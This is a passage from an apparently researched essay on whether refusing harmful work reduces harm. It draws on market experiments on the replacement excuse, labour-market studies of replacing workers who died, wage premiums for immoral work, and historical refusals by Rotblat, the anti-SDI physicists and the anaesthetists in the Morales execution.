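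Ziegler and colleagues varied how much each person could trade. In two versions, traders had a limit of one or three units each, and the market could complete all its trades only if everyone took part, so a seller who stayed out prevented some harm. The third version had no limit. Any seller could supply the whole market, so if one stayed out, the others could make all the trades she had passed up.

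| | Limit of one unit each | Limit of three units each | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trades per round | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Share of possible trades made | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| Share of people who tried to make the least profitable trades | 16% | 32% | 83% |

In the two limited markets, conscientious people reduced the harm by more than a fifth. With a limit of three units, they saved about 3.3 donations per round on average, compared with about 0.15 without a limit. The results for limits of one and three units were statistically indistinguishable, so trading more units did not by itself make people behave worse. Behaviour changed when others could take over the trades that someone refused.

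The traders still thought the trades were wrong. At the end, Ziegler and colleagues paid people for correctly guessing how most others in their session would rate someone who took €1 and cancelled a €1.50 donation. The average rating was "somewhat socially inappropriate" or slightly worse, and hardly differed between the three markets. One participant wrote after the experiment that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". When the traders decided privately, only 9 per cent would cancel a donation for €0.20.

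This behaviour can sustain itself. If ten people all dislike a trade but each expects the others to make it, all ten may trade, confirming what each expected. A newcomer who watched them would learn that she was replaceable but might wrongly conclude that nobody cared. The participants made a similar mistake. After trading in the three-unit and unlimited markets, they believed their peers were more selfish than they were. They also valued the donations less, asking about 20 cents less than before to cancel one.

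To test whether expectations caused the trading, Ziegler and colleagues recruited another 200 people for unlimited markets. Just before one of the less profitable trades, half of them saw figures from an earlier session in which most people had tried to make that trade, and the other half saw figures from a session in which nobody had. On average, the first group expected 7.3 of the nine other traders to try, and the second group expected 3.6. Among those with the first chance to make offers, 70 per cent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 per cent of the second.

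This is good evidence that expectations about other people affect conduct, but it doesn't show that the replacement excuse was the reason. A trader who hears that nobody else traded learns that the outcome may depend on her, but also that other people seem to disapprove, so she might hold back to conform. In an earlier version, the researchers also asked people how likely it was that the next trade depended on them, which is much closer to the excuse. The answers were unrelated to the same people's estimates of how many others would trade, and didn't predict who traded as those estimates did. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the question was too hard to answer in the middle of a market. The contrast between the limited and unlimited markets is therefore stronger evidence that the excuse affects conduct than anything people said about their beliefs.

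### Whether the least moral trader sets the total

The unlimited market could have produced nearly complete trade even if nobody had used the excuse. Suppose four of the five sellers refuse to trade, while the fifth doesn't care about vaccines and the buyers are willing. If each seller is limited to three units, the fifth makes three trades and the four refusals prevent the other twelve. Without the limit, he makes all fifteen. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection. The people with the fewest scruples take over the trades that others refuse, so the least moral trader determines the total.

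Market selection would leave the last trades to a few unscrupulous people, whereas the replacement excuse would lead people who dislike the trades to make them too. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked everyone beforehand how much money they would need to cancel a donation. In the unlimited market, 94 per cent of those who cared less about the donation than the median person tried to make the least profitable trades, as did 72 per cent of those who cared more. This fits widespread use of the excuse much better than selection.

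The researchers then formed some markets entirely from people with middling views and told the participants this. These groups still made 99.8 per cent of the possible trades, even without the least scrupulous people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that selection had at most a minor role.

The evidence shows that selection wasn't needed to produce the result, but not that selection would be weak if people rejected the excuse. Trading was almost complete in every unlimited market, so unscrupulous people could have added little to it. If most traders had refused on principle, one indifferent seller and one indifferent buyer could still have made all fifteen trades. This case matters most to a person wondering what her own refusal achieves.

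An employee can usually hold only one full-time job, so she resembles a trader with a limit. But in a slack labour market, other applicants can take the post she refuses, just as other traders could take over trades once the limit was gone. Firms can resemble the unlimited traders, since a contractor with room to expand can take on work that several rivals have turned down. For a similar reason, Ziegler and colleagues doubted that dissolving Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, would end the opioid crisis. They thought limiting how much each seller could trade was more promising.

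### Whether a social norm restrains people

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They ran a series of experiments to test whether people are more willing to act selfishly when someone else could otherwise take the same opportunity. The result depended on whether people shared a norm that the selfish act was immoral.

The working-paper version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), states this most plainly. When no norm condemned a selfish act, people were more inclined to do it if another participant could do it in their place, but they did not use this excuse when a norm did condemn the act. In the summary of a 2015 seminar talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling had described people facing a clear norm as "insensitive" to the possibility of replacement, meaning that they behaved as if only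 their own conduct mattered.

The working paper reported "a clear pattern", but the published article is much more cautious, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. This leaves open whether a norm usually does so. It also describes the effect as limited, whereas the earlier versions said people ignored the excuse altogether. Failing to detect an effect doesn't establish that there is none. The published claim is safer to rely on, but it doesn't assure us that people who think a job is wrong will turn it down when others are waiting for it.

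Other evidence suggests that many people do refuse. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, recruited a varied sample of German adults for online markets of about 600 people. Each seller had one coupon. If she sold it, she and the buyer shared €18, and if not, the money paid for 50 doses of measles vaccine. Most people stayed out of the market and earned nothing. They were at least partly replaceable. When more sellers than buyers accepted the market price, some sellers went without a trade, so if a seller who traded had stayed out, another would have sold a coupon instead. But traders couldn't know in advance which side would have the surplus.

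In one version of this experiment, people could promise to stay out if some percentage of the others did too. A significant share of buyers and sellers made such promises, and the percentages they asked for were fairly low. These promises resemble the conditional pledge among engineers, except that the experimenters enforced them automatically. In another version, each trader had an observer who could give up some of her own money to fine the trader for trading, and most observers were willing to do so. Strangers who disapprove of a trade may therefore act against it if the rules allow, whereas in Ziegler's markets they could only watch or join in.

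### Hearing the excuse from someone else

In Ziegler's unlimited market, the excuse was true. In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary conference draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) studied what happens when people only read the excuse. They surveyed 2,369 German adults about three purchases, each with a cheaper option that caused more carbon emissions. For example, people could choose between an €85 flight and a €110 train from Munich to Paris. Some also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take their place.

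The sentence raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who read no extra text. Across the whole sample, 35 per cent chose the flight. A similar sentence raised the share choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence for this was weak, and it had no clear effect on the choice between German and New Zealand apples. A different excuse, that the seat might stay empty or the product might go to waste, had a stronger effect on all three choices, and raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points. Neutral facts about the purchases had no significant effect.

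The flights and shirts were hypothetical, but some consequences were real. The researchers picked a fifth of the participants and carried out one of each person's three choices. Participants received the €25 saving if they had chosen the flight, or triggered a donation to reduce emissions if they had chosen the train. If a participant turned down the €25, nobody else could take it, so the excuse did not apply to the only real stakes. The small effect therefore seems to come from the story participants had read, not from a change in what their choice could achieve.

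The groups also differed somewhat by chance. People who read the replacement excuse were less likely than those who read nothing extra to have finished academic secondary school, and more likely to support the AfD, a party opposed to climate policies. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for these differences, but the results remain provisional.

### Why the results clash

The studies disagree most sharply about norms. Bartling and Özdemir suggest that a clear norm can limit the excuse, but traders in the unlimited market agreed that cancelling donations was wrong and did it anyway. One possible reason is that their norm was weak. Most of them rated the trade closer to "somewhat" than to "very" inappropriate, and they judged it less harshly in a market than in a private decision. People may also stop following a norm they approve of once they see that nobody else follows it. After each trade, the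 traders saw a reminder of the cancelled donation and then watched others go on trading. In the German online markets, people chose only once, so they never saw anyone break the norm.

The markets also differed. A trader in the unlimited market had 14 seconds to respond and up to fifteen chances per round to give in. Repetition may explain why the overall level of trading was so much higher than among Riehm and colleagues' participants, but it can't by itself explain why the limit mattered, since the limited markets ran for the same number of rounds. Age may also have contributed to the higher level of trading, since Ziegler's participants were 21 on average and older people in the German sample were more likely to refuse.

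Findings also conflict on markets in which nobody is replaceable. Bartling and colleagues found that bargaining made no difference once they allowed for repetition. Ziegler and colleagues also allowed for repetition, but found that 89 per cent of people in the market with a limit of one unit cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once in four rounds, compared with 59 per cent of those deciding alone. Their market had ten traders instead of two, which might explain the difference, but neither study tested this. Ziegler and colleagues had also not planned the comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

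The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. People who rate what is appropriate have no money at stake, and the flight in Danzer and Holzmann's survey had only a one-in-fifteen chance of paying the €25 saving. In the unlimited market, people acted against their own stated standards for about ten cents a trade. An engineer who says in a survey that she would never work on weapons shows what she thinks is right, but her answer is weak evidence of what she would do if her colleagues were accepting such work.

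The stakes were also tiny compared with those of a job. No volunteer risked a career or had to carry out the harm in person every day for years. An engineer has weeks to decide, and her friends and family will know what she does for a living. Both may make her more likely to follow her conscience than an anonymous trader with 14 seconds to respond. But she would be giving up a salary, whereas the traders who kept to their principles at the end of a round lost only about ten cents.

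## Labour-market studies of lost workers and reluctant applicants

To find out how replaceable workers are, economists study what employers do after a worker suddenly dies or is injured. Such losses usually have nothing to do with the firm's prospects. Ordinary departures are a poor guide because people often leave firms that are doing badly, and those firms would have hired fewer people anyway.

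The loss must also be unrelated to the quality of the available substitutes. *The Value of a Chance* (2025), a study of baseball teams that lost a leading player to injury, checked whether teams with weaker reserves suffered more of these injuries. It found little sign that they did, so the comparison between teams is fair.

Sudden deaths are the nearest available test of how replaceable workers are, but they differ from refused offers. When a worker dies, the firm loses someone who knows the work and has to start looking for a replacement. An engineer who declines an offer has never learnt the work, and the employer is already recruiting and usually has other candidates. A death also removes a worker from the labour market, while someone who refuses an offer takes a job elsewhere. Studies of deaths are therefore a better guide to the effects of resigning than of refusing an offer, and they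 probably overstate how much trouble a refusal causes.

### After a death at a small German firm

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 sudden deaths of workers between 1980 and 2007. The workers were all under 65 and had full-time jobs at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. The researchers left out anyone who had been in hospital, or off sick for six weeks or more, in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died with one of the same age, sex and education and similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year. Employment and pay at the two groups of firms had moved in parallel before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

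In the first year after a death, the firm had 0.34 fewer workers on average than its counterpart. The gap was 0.12 in the second year, and after that it was too small to distinguish from zero. Over the two years, the firm lost about 0.46 of a year's work, or five and a half months. The engineer in the first section would do 100 units of harm a year, so a gap of that size would prevent 46 units, nearly twice as much as the three-month delay assumed there.

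The firm lost less than this if coworkers worked longer hours to cover for the person who died. Jäger and colleagues found no significant change in hours, but they had data on hours for only a few years and may have missed some overtime.

The firms made 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third, or about 0.7 in total. The rest of the gap closed because the remaining staff became slightly less likely to leave, and because some of the workers who died would have left anyway. About 89 per cent of the extra hiring was in the same broad occupation as the worker who died. The new recruits were also older and more experienced than the people these firms would otherwise have hired, so they resembled the workers they replaced.

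These results describe only what happened inside the firm that lost the worker. Jäger and colleagues did not follow the vacancy chain to other employers, so they don't give the non-replacement share for a whole industry, which could be higher or lower than the loss at the first firm suggests.

After a death, each remaining full-time worker also earned about €187 more in the following year, a rise of 0.7 per cent. Over five years, the combined pay of all the co-workers rose by €4,241, about 13 per cent of what the dead worker had earned in a year. If the firm could have found an equally good substitute at once, it would have had no reason to pay the others more. Fewer co-workers left after a death, which suggests that the rise was not compensation for a sadder or more worrying workplace, since such a workplace should have made more of them leave.

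Jäger and colleagues used these changes to fit a model in which each extra hire costs more than the last. In their main estimates, replacing one more worker cost the firm between 1.5 and 2.8 years of a worker's pay. In surveys, employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The higher figures include spending on keeping other staff and losses while a newcomer learns the job, but they depend heavily on the model. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that co-workers earned more because they worked longer hours, the cost fell to 0.65 years' pay. A different assumption about competition between firms raised it to 4.4 years' pay, but implied that new recruits had negative wages.

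Even at the lower figure, losing an experienced worker is expensive, but the firms bore the expense and returned to their usual size within about two years. Someone who resigns from a harmful firm may therefore cost it a lot of money while preventing only a few months of work. The money matters more if the firm is close to cancelling a project or closing.

The study provides little evidence about large employers, where the effect of losing one worker is harder to detect, and it excludes government bodies and non-profit organisations. A state weapons laboratory that can't raise anyone's pay might respond quite differently.

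### Specialised skills and thin local markets

The pay rises were largest for people who could most easily take over the dead worker's tasks. Co-workers in the same broad occupation gained €224 in the first year, while those in other occupations gained about a third less. A death in an occupation where pay rises little with experience had no clear effect on colleagues' pay. Where pay rises more with experience, which suggests that the work takes longer to learn, a death raised colleagues' pay by about €200 in the first year.

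When a manager died, however, the pay of the remaining staff tended to fall, especially for those in other occupations, probably because they had relied on the manager and their own work was worth less without one. The estimates are imprecise because the sample contained relatively few managers. If they are right, replacing someone many others depend on takes more than filling one post, and a harmful project could lose more than her own labour when she leaves.

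Economists have long expected workers to be harder to replace in a thin labour market, where few people nearby do the same kind of work. Jäger and colleagues compared places where the dead worker's occupation was rare with places where it was unusually common. Co-workers in the same occupation gained €187 in the thin markets and €122 in the thick ones. Pay also rose more in sparsely populated areas (€250) than in dense ones (€105). But none of these differences was statistically significant, and the evidence on hiring was mixed. In the researchers' model, replacement costs are about twice as high in thin markets, but the model relies on the same uncertain differences, so it adds no independent support.

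More surprisingly, co-workers' pay rose after a death by at least as much where unemployment was high as where it was low, even though a firm should find it easier to replace someone when many people are out of work. This may be because a firm with many applicants has to spend more effort sorting the suitable from the unsuitable, which fits the earlier warning that a long list of applicants is poor evidence of slack.

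### When one jobseeker's gain is another's loss

A French experiment gives more direct evidence on slack. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied whether young, educated jobseekers who found work through a support programme were simply taking jobs from others. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose the individuals within each market.

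The first lottery matters because comparing people who got help with their unhelped neighbours can mislead. Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and the programme helps 100 of them. Without it, 40 people in each hundred would have found work. With it, 46 of the helped group and 36 of the second group find work. Only two more people are working, because four of the first group's six extra jobs came at the second group's expense, but comparing the two groups suggests that the programme produced ten jobs. Comparing the town with a similar one where nobody got help would reveal the second group's loss.

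After eight months, jobseekers helped by the French programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those it had not helped. But Crépon and colleagues found that the advantage was temporary and appeared to come partly from displacing other jobseekers. This displacement was worse in weak labour markets and where educated jobseekers competed mainly with one another. The programme seemed to bring very little net benefit.

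Applied in reverse, the experiment's result suggests that when someone stops competing for a job, another jobseeker often gets it. In the invented town, if six people who would have found work stopped looking, others would take four of those jobs and the other two jobs would disappear. In a weak labour market, others would probably take more than four. This supports the view that refusing a job achieves least where many similar people want it, though it doesn't show that refusing achieves nothing.

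The reversal is only an inference. The programme made people better at looking for work, and a person who refuses to work in one industry doesn't stop looking. If she takes a useful job in a slack economy instead, her choice could make little difference in either job, because other people would fill the harmful one and would have filled the useful one without her.

Crépon's results and the German evidence on unemployment concern different workers, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The French jobseekers were young people competing for similar posts, whereas the German workers who died had spent an average of about nine years at their firms. A weak labour market may have many people who could replace a new graduate but hardly any who could replace an experienced specialist.

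### When a leading scientist is gone

A research laboratory can fill a post and still end up pursuing different ideas. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues showed in 2010 that when a star scientist died, the star's co-authors suffered a lasting fall in their own output. Filling the vacant post would not by itself make up for this loss, which is separate from the loss of the star's own papers.

The effect on a whole field is less clear. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that a new scientific truth prevails mainly because its opponents eventually die. It examined the fields of 452 eminent academic life scientists who died prematurely. After these deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published far fewer articles in the field, but other scientists published 8.6 per cent more on average. Many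 of these other scientists were new to the field and drew on different earlier research. Their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Output therefore fell among collaborators and rose among everyone else, and the field changed direction. Whether the total recovered depends on how much of the field's work each group did. If collaborators had written 20 of a field's 100 articles a year, an 8.6 per cent rise among everyone else would add about seven articles, enough to offset a fall of roughly a third among the collaborators.

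The newcomers appear to have stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge such eminent scientists, who did not seem to block them by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that leading scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

This makes a star's departure from harmful research hard to assess. Former collaborators may achieve less, which would slow the work. But outsiders may then bring in better ideas, and the field could become more dangerous. It might also change direction and become safer. None of this applies to a new graduate who turns down a junior post, because nobody was staying out of the field for fear of contradicting her. A scientist who leaves on principle, unlike one who has died, can also argue against the research.

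Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss in a 2012 paper. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities, including some of the country's best scientists. Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no evidence that they became less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones.

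That does not necessarily contradict the effect of a star's death on co-authors, because colleagues in the same department are not always collaborators. Waldinger also found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse if their department had lost eminent professors. In later work, he found that departments that lost scientists produced less research for decades, whereas those whose buildings Allied bombs had destroyed recovered fairly soon. The scientists who stayed kept up their own output, but their departments never fully made up for the loss of their colleagues.

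The size of the loss may explain why. A university that loses one physicist can recruit from another, but in 1933 many universities lost people at the same time, and the government had banned many of the best candidates. One specialist's refusal is similarly a poor guide to what would happen if many left a harmful field together. The dismissed scientists who escaped abroad often kept working, so Germany lost more than science did. In the same way, a weapons researcher who moves to a rival laboratory would weaken one employer without doing much to reduce weapons research overall.

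### What reluctance costs an employer

The workers in these studies did not choose to leave for moral reasons. Evidence that moral objections affect the labour market comes mainly from pay. In 1776, Adam Smith attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of actors and opera singers partly to the public's low opinion of their professions. He argued that if people stopped looking down on this work, more would apply and pay would fall.

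Suppose a weapons firm needs 1,000 engineers, and similar civilian jobs pay €50,000 a year. Only 700 suitable engineers have no objection to weapons, and the others want at least €5,000 extra, so the firm has to offer €55,000 to fill its posts. Unless it can pay people different amounts for the same job, it has to pay the extra €5,000 to all 1,000, including the 700 who would have come for less. The objections of 300 people therefore cost it €5 million a year. If 1,200 suitable engineers had no objection, the firm would pay no premium, even if one more of them refused.

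Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether industries seen as immoral pay more in Switzerland. They asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral 20 industries were, and compared the ratings with a large official survey of wages from 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for differences such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties, they found that pay was 14.8 per cent higher in an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral.

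The researchers had picked those industries themselves and worried that they might unconsciously have chosen ones that suited their theory. So they had research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study choose a second list of 50. With this list, the premium was 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using ratings from 303 people who broadly represented the Swiss public. These smaller figures are safer to rely on because the choice of industries was more independent.

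According to Schneider and colleagues, the economist Robert Frank had already found in 1996 that professions and firms with a poor reputation for social responsibility paid more, though he used narrower samples. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found in Swedish records that workers differ substantially in which firms they prefer, and that job features other than pay explain a large part of the differences in wages. They did not study moral objections in particular, but their results make it more plausible that a widespread dislike of certain employers would affect pay.

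None of these comparisons proves that moral reluctance causes the premium. Banks and tobacco companies may pay well because they make large profits or demand longer hours. There is also anecdotal evidence of reluctance. Recruiters have said that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, and tobacco companies have told shareholders that their image makes recruiting difficult.

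To isolate the cause, Schneider and colleagues created an artificial labour market in which only the morality of the work varied. In groups of six, 240 students competed for jobs over 15 rounds by stating the pay they wanted. In some groups, the job was to give a client honest advice. In others, it was to recommend the one option out of ten that would earn the client nothing and cancel a malaria treatment for a child, and to claim in writing that it was the best for both. The students could see one another's photographs and who had taken which jobs.

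The dishonest job paid on average 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the honest one, which paid roughly three. The premium grew over the rounds, although students who stayed out could see others earning the higher pay. Because the simulated employers would pay only so much, the groups with dishonest work also filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round. Refusing therefore raised employers' costs and prevented some of the harm, as the theory predicts when employers hire less as wages rise.

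If moral reluctance explained the whole Swiss wage premium, the loss of jobs would be similar. With a premium of 9.1 per cent and a demand elasticity of 0.5, an industry would employ between 4 and 5 per cent fewer people than if nobody objected to the work. But that is the combined effect of everyone's reluctance, and much of the extra pay goes to workers who don't object.

### Who takes the job instead

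Before the market opened, Schneider and colleagues had tested each student's honesty. Each student privately saw the result of a die roll and reported it to another participant, earning more for a higher number. A false report could also reduce the donation for malaria treatment. Sixty-six of the 240 students lied for their own benefit. In a typical round, 91 per cent of these liars applied for the dishonest job, compared with 62 per cent of the others. More than a fifth of the others never applied for it, though they could have asked for up to 50 francs. When the work was honest, nearly everyone applied and the two groups asked for similar pay.

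If the people with the strongest objections stay away, an employer's staff will care less about the harm than the population it recruits from does. Economists call this sorting. There are signs of it outside the laboratory too. In a questionnaire several days before the experiment, the students who later lied said they were more willing than the rest to work for companies and industries that other people considered immoral. These answers were hypothetical, but the students who gave them also took more of the dishonest jobs in the experiment.

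A second experiment, with 354 students, came much closer to the dilemma of Williams's chemist George. Each round had four harmful jobs, and computerised workers did any that the students refused. Whoever took a job had to choose a false statement playing down gun deaths among American children, and the researchers later showed these statements to people in the United States. The worker also had to move money, normally 0.60 francs, from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun controls. A student could give up 0.20 francs of her own pay to move only 0.40, but the computers always moved the full amount.

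A student who cared only about reducing the harm had no reason to stay away. By taking the job, she could move less money than a computer or an indifferent classmate would. Yet the more honest students were still less likely to apply and asked for more pay when they did:

| | Students who lied in the die game | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the harmful job in a typical round | 96.8% | 79.4% |
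| Average pay requested by those who applied | 1.13 francs | 1.98 francs |
| Gave up pay to act more ethically once hired (harmful and beneficial jobs combined) | 16% | 40% |

One participant gave up substantial earnings and left the laboratory on moral grounds, despite knowing that this would not change the donations. The harmful job paid about half a franc more than a similar job that moved money the other way, towards gun safety. Schneider and colleagues concluded that people were mainly trying to avoid personal involvement in immoral work. That motive resembles what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, but some students may have been protecting their reputations, since others could see their choices. Most of the honest students still applied, so the principle deterred only a minority in any one round.

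The last row of the table gives a rough measure of how much worse a less scrupulous replacement might be. At those rates, a student who had lied would transfer 0.57 francs on average and one who had not would transfer 0.52, a difference of about 9 per cent. All the jobs in this experiment went ahead, so a scrupulous student who let a liar take her place slightly increased the harm. In a real market, the earlier formula implies that her refusal would still reduce harm if more than about 8 per cent of her work remained undone. But the students had little freedom in how they did the job, since even the most considerate could reduce the transfer by only a third. A manager who decides which customers may buy weapons has much more freedom, so the harm depends more on who holds the job.

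The researchers expected people in the harmful jobs to make the ethical sacrifice of 0.20 francs less often than people in the beneficial jobs, because the harmful jobs would attract those who cared less. Instead, people in the harmful jobs made it about twice as often, 34 per cent of the time against 17 per cent. Some may have been trying to make up for taking the job, while those in the beneficial jobs may have felt that they had already done enough. The harmful jobs also paid more, and people made the sacrifice more readily when pay was high. After adjusting for pay, the gap shrank to about ten percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had not designed the experiment to separate these explanations. If higher pay was part of the reason, the students who refused the harmful jobs helped to improve the conduct of those who took them by pushing up the pay.

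## Historical cases of refusal

Few of the workers in the labour-market studies had any moral objection to their jobs. The historical cases involve scientists, doctors and software engineers who did object, and who refused. Each case happened only once, so we can't observe what would have happened if the refusers had stayed. We can still ask who refused, how many others could have done the work, whether the work went ahead and what else changed.

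### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began research on an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one first. In January 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the American bomb. Two months later, as Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to Rotblat about the danger of a nuclear arms race. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

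There is no sign that Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project delayed the atomic bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he described his main job as an experiment on the gamma rays that accompany nuclear fission. Somebody may have had to finish his measurements, but they were one task in a project that employed more than 100,000 people. The United States tested a bomb less than seven months after he left and dropped two on Japan within another month.

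At the time, Rotblat's refusal could not set the kind of persuasive example that Glover had in mind, because his colleagues never learned the reason for it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

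Some of Rotblat's colleagues might have listened. Many had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb, and Rotblat later described several reasons why they stayed after that fear had gone. The most common was scientific curiosity. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. A pledge to leave only if others also leave is meant to remove that fear.

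Rotblat spent the rest of his career in medical physics and much of his spare time campaigning against nuclear weapons. He organised a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy, the Atom Train, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Rotblat's fame as a refuser may have helped him win the prize, but it probably did little to get Pugwash started. Wilkie and Connor, in a newspaper profile written when he won, called him the world's first anti-nuclear protester because he had walked out. But Rotblat told his interviewer that for a long time he had not wanted to discuss this part of his life, and that he wrote about it only when the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him. That was in 1985, when Pugwash was nearly 30 years old.

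Rotblat might well have become a campaigner even if he had stayed at Los Alamos until the end. An obituary republished by Portside traces his mission to his horror at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Rotblat himself mentioned what he had learned at Los Alamos about the hydrogen bomb. Scientists who did stay knew about both, and he met some of them again at Pugwash.

### The pledge against Star Wars

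In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking academics to sign a pledge never to seek or accept its money. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers argued that university researchers would lend the programme their institutions' prestige just when it needed support in Congress. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the programme, which could work even if other scientists did the research.

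By May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported the organisers' claim that 57 per cent of the faculty at the 20 leading physics departments had signed. John Kogut, one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 departments (*Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*).

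Many other researchers applied for the money. A spokesman for the programme told the Los Angeles Times that its university division had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them, or about 300. Even if the signers would otherwise have sent in another 2,000, the number of grants would have been the same. The funded proposals might have been weaker without the signers, who included Nobel laureates such as Steven Weinberg, but the division still had ten proposals to choose from for each grant.

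The number of signatures also overstates how much labour the pledge withheld. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, claimed that the vast majority of signers worked in fields the programme had no use for. He had an interest in playing down the pledge, but he was probably right about many of them. One signer, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, was an astrophysicist known for his theory of stars. A scientist who would never have applied gave up nothing by signing and took nothing away from the programme. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

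The pledge had a better chance of influencing the debate. Most of Princeton's physicists and mathematicians signed it, and they told reporters they wanted to show that the scientific community did not support the programme (NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*). Opposition also spread to people nearer the work. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), current and former scientists at government and industrial laboratories expressed serious concerns about the programme. The names on the letter include Ken Thompson, who co-wrote the Unix operating system, and the Nobel laureate Robert Wilson.

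Supporters also organised. Sweet reported that about 90 scientists, including Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, had joined a committee that thought it unscientific to oppose the research so early. Its members also thought that defending people against nuclear attack made good moral sense, whereas Kogut believed the programme would make nuclear war more likely.

Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for both before the pledge and in the years after it. The United States never built the shield, and in 1993 the Clinton administration turned to more modest defences. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and several of the most ambitious technologies had disappointed their backers. The pledge gave sceptical members of Congress evidence that many physicists agreed with them, but we can't tell whether it changed any votes.

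### Two anaesthetists and the execution of Michael Morales

In February 2006, two anaesthetists halted the execution of Michael Morales in California by withdrawing a few hours beforehand. A court had sentenced him to death in 1983 for the rape and murder of 17-year-old Terri Winchell. California executed people with a sedative, then a drug that paralyses the muscles, then one that stops the heart. Morales had sued the state, arguing that if the sedative failed, he would feel extreme pain and the paralysis would hide it. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*, his lawyers cited state records suggesting that at least six earlier prisoners might have been conscious during their executions.

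On 14 February, Judge Jeremy Fogel ruled that the state could execute Morales only if it used the sedative alone or had a medically qualified person check that he was unconscious (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman*). Until then, the state had not needed a doctor to check this. The state chose the second option and first proposed the prison warden, who had no medical training. Human Rights Watch reports that the judge quickly rejected him. The state then found two anaesthetists who were willing to attend.

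They had expected to help ensure that the execution was humane, much as George might take the weapons job to slow the research down. Then they learned how closely the courts expected them to be involved. American Medical News (2006) quoted their statement that "what is being asked of us now is ethically unacceptable". Fogel then allowed the state to use the sedative alone, provided that a licensed medical professional injected it inside the execution chamber. The state planned the execution for 7.30 that evening, before the death warrant expired at midnight, but called it off two hours before it was due to start.

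In the Los Angeles Times report *State Halts Execution to Review Procedure*, the prison's spokesman gave two explanations: the state could not find any medical professional willing to give the injection, and the warden thought it unethical to approach someone who might lose their licence by agreeing. It is therefore unclear how many people, if any, the state asked.

California had thousands of anaesthetists, but these two were hard to replace because the court order ruled out prison staff and the warrant left almost no time to find another doctor. If one qualified person in 50 would have agreed, the state would have had about an 18 per cent chance of finding somebody by asking ten people that afternoon, and about a 98 per cent chance by asking 200 over several months. The American Medical Association, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the California Medical Association all opposed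 doctors' taking part, which would lower these chances.

Both the lawsuit and the refusal were needed to stop the execution that night. The state needed the anaesthetists only because of the lawsuit, and Morales would probably have died if they had not refused, because a federal appeals court and the Supreme Court had already declined to intervene. When the state failed to meet Fogel's conditions, his order automatically required a delay and a full hearing. In December 2006 he ordered the state to revise its procedure.

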